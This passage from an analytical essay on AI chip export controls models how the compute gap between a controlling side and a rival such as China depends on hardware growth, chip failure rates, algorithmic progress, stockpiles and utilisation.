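The gap in computing power between the controller and the rival depends mostly on how fast the controller's computing power grows. Raising that growth from 1.5-fold to 2.6-fold a year makes the gap after four years nine times as large, while raising the rival's chip failure rate from zero to 9% makes it less than 1.5 times as large. The controller's growth depends on how much money and electricity its side can find, and little on anything it does to the rival.

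### What the equation leaves out

The largest omission is better algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *GATE* uses a slower range, in which the requirement halves every 9 to 16 months. It also distinguishes better hardware, which helps only those who can buy new chips, from better software, which improves every chip already in use. A country under blockade could therefore still benefit from better software.

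At the slowest of those rates, a chip would do 1.7 times as much useful work each year as it did the year before, so a stock losing 5% of its chips a year would still become 1.6 times as capable each year. The rival might not get all the improvements, since the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. The controller would also benefit from better software, so the gap would not necessarily close.

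Stockpiles of finished chips would delay any decline. A reserve of *K* chips covers *K*/(*hS*) years of failures. At a 5% annual failure rate, the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would replace China's losses for more than six years, if Beijing let them in. Barnett warns that states expecting a worldwide ban might hoard chips, which would make the starting stock larger and harder to find.

The equation also treats every working chip as equally busy. One of ChinaTalk's analysts assumed that only a fifth of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. If so, China could lose half of them and do the same work by keeping the rest busier, though some idle chips may be hard to use because of who owns them or where they are. Frequent breakdowns, however, reduce the work that the remaining chips can do. Li and colleagues mention that Meta spent 56% of the training time for its OPT-175B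 model dealing with failures. A rival with old chips and no vendor support could lose useful work faster than it lost chips.

Finally, some tasks need a fixed amount of computing power, however much anyone else has. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. If China's fabs stopped completely, its 1.8 million H100e would take 58 years to fall below 100,000 at 5% a year, 32 years at 9% and 14 years at 20%. On the wear-out curve, it would take 11 years. Running a finished model takes only a few GPUs. A rival 46 times further behind has probably lost any race to build the best system, but it could still run a model that helps design weapons or break into computer networks as long as it had a handful of working chips.
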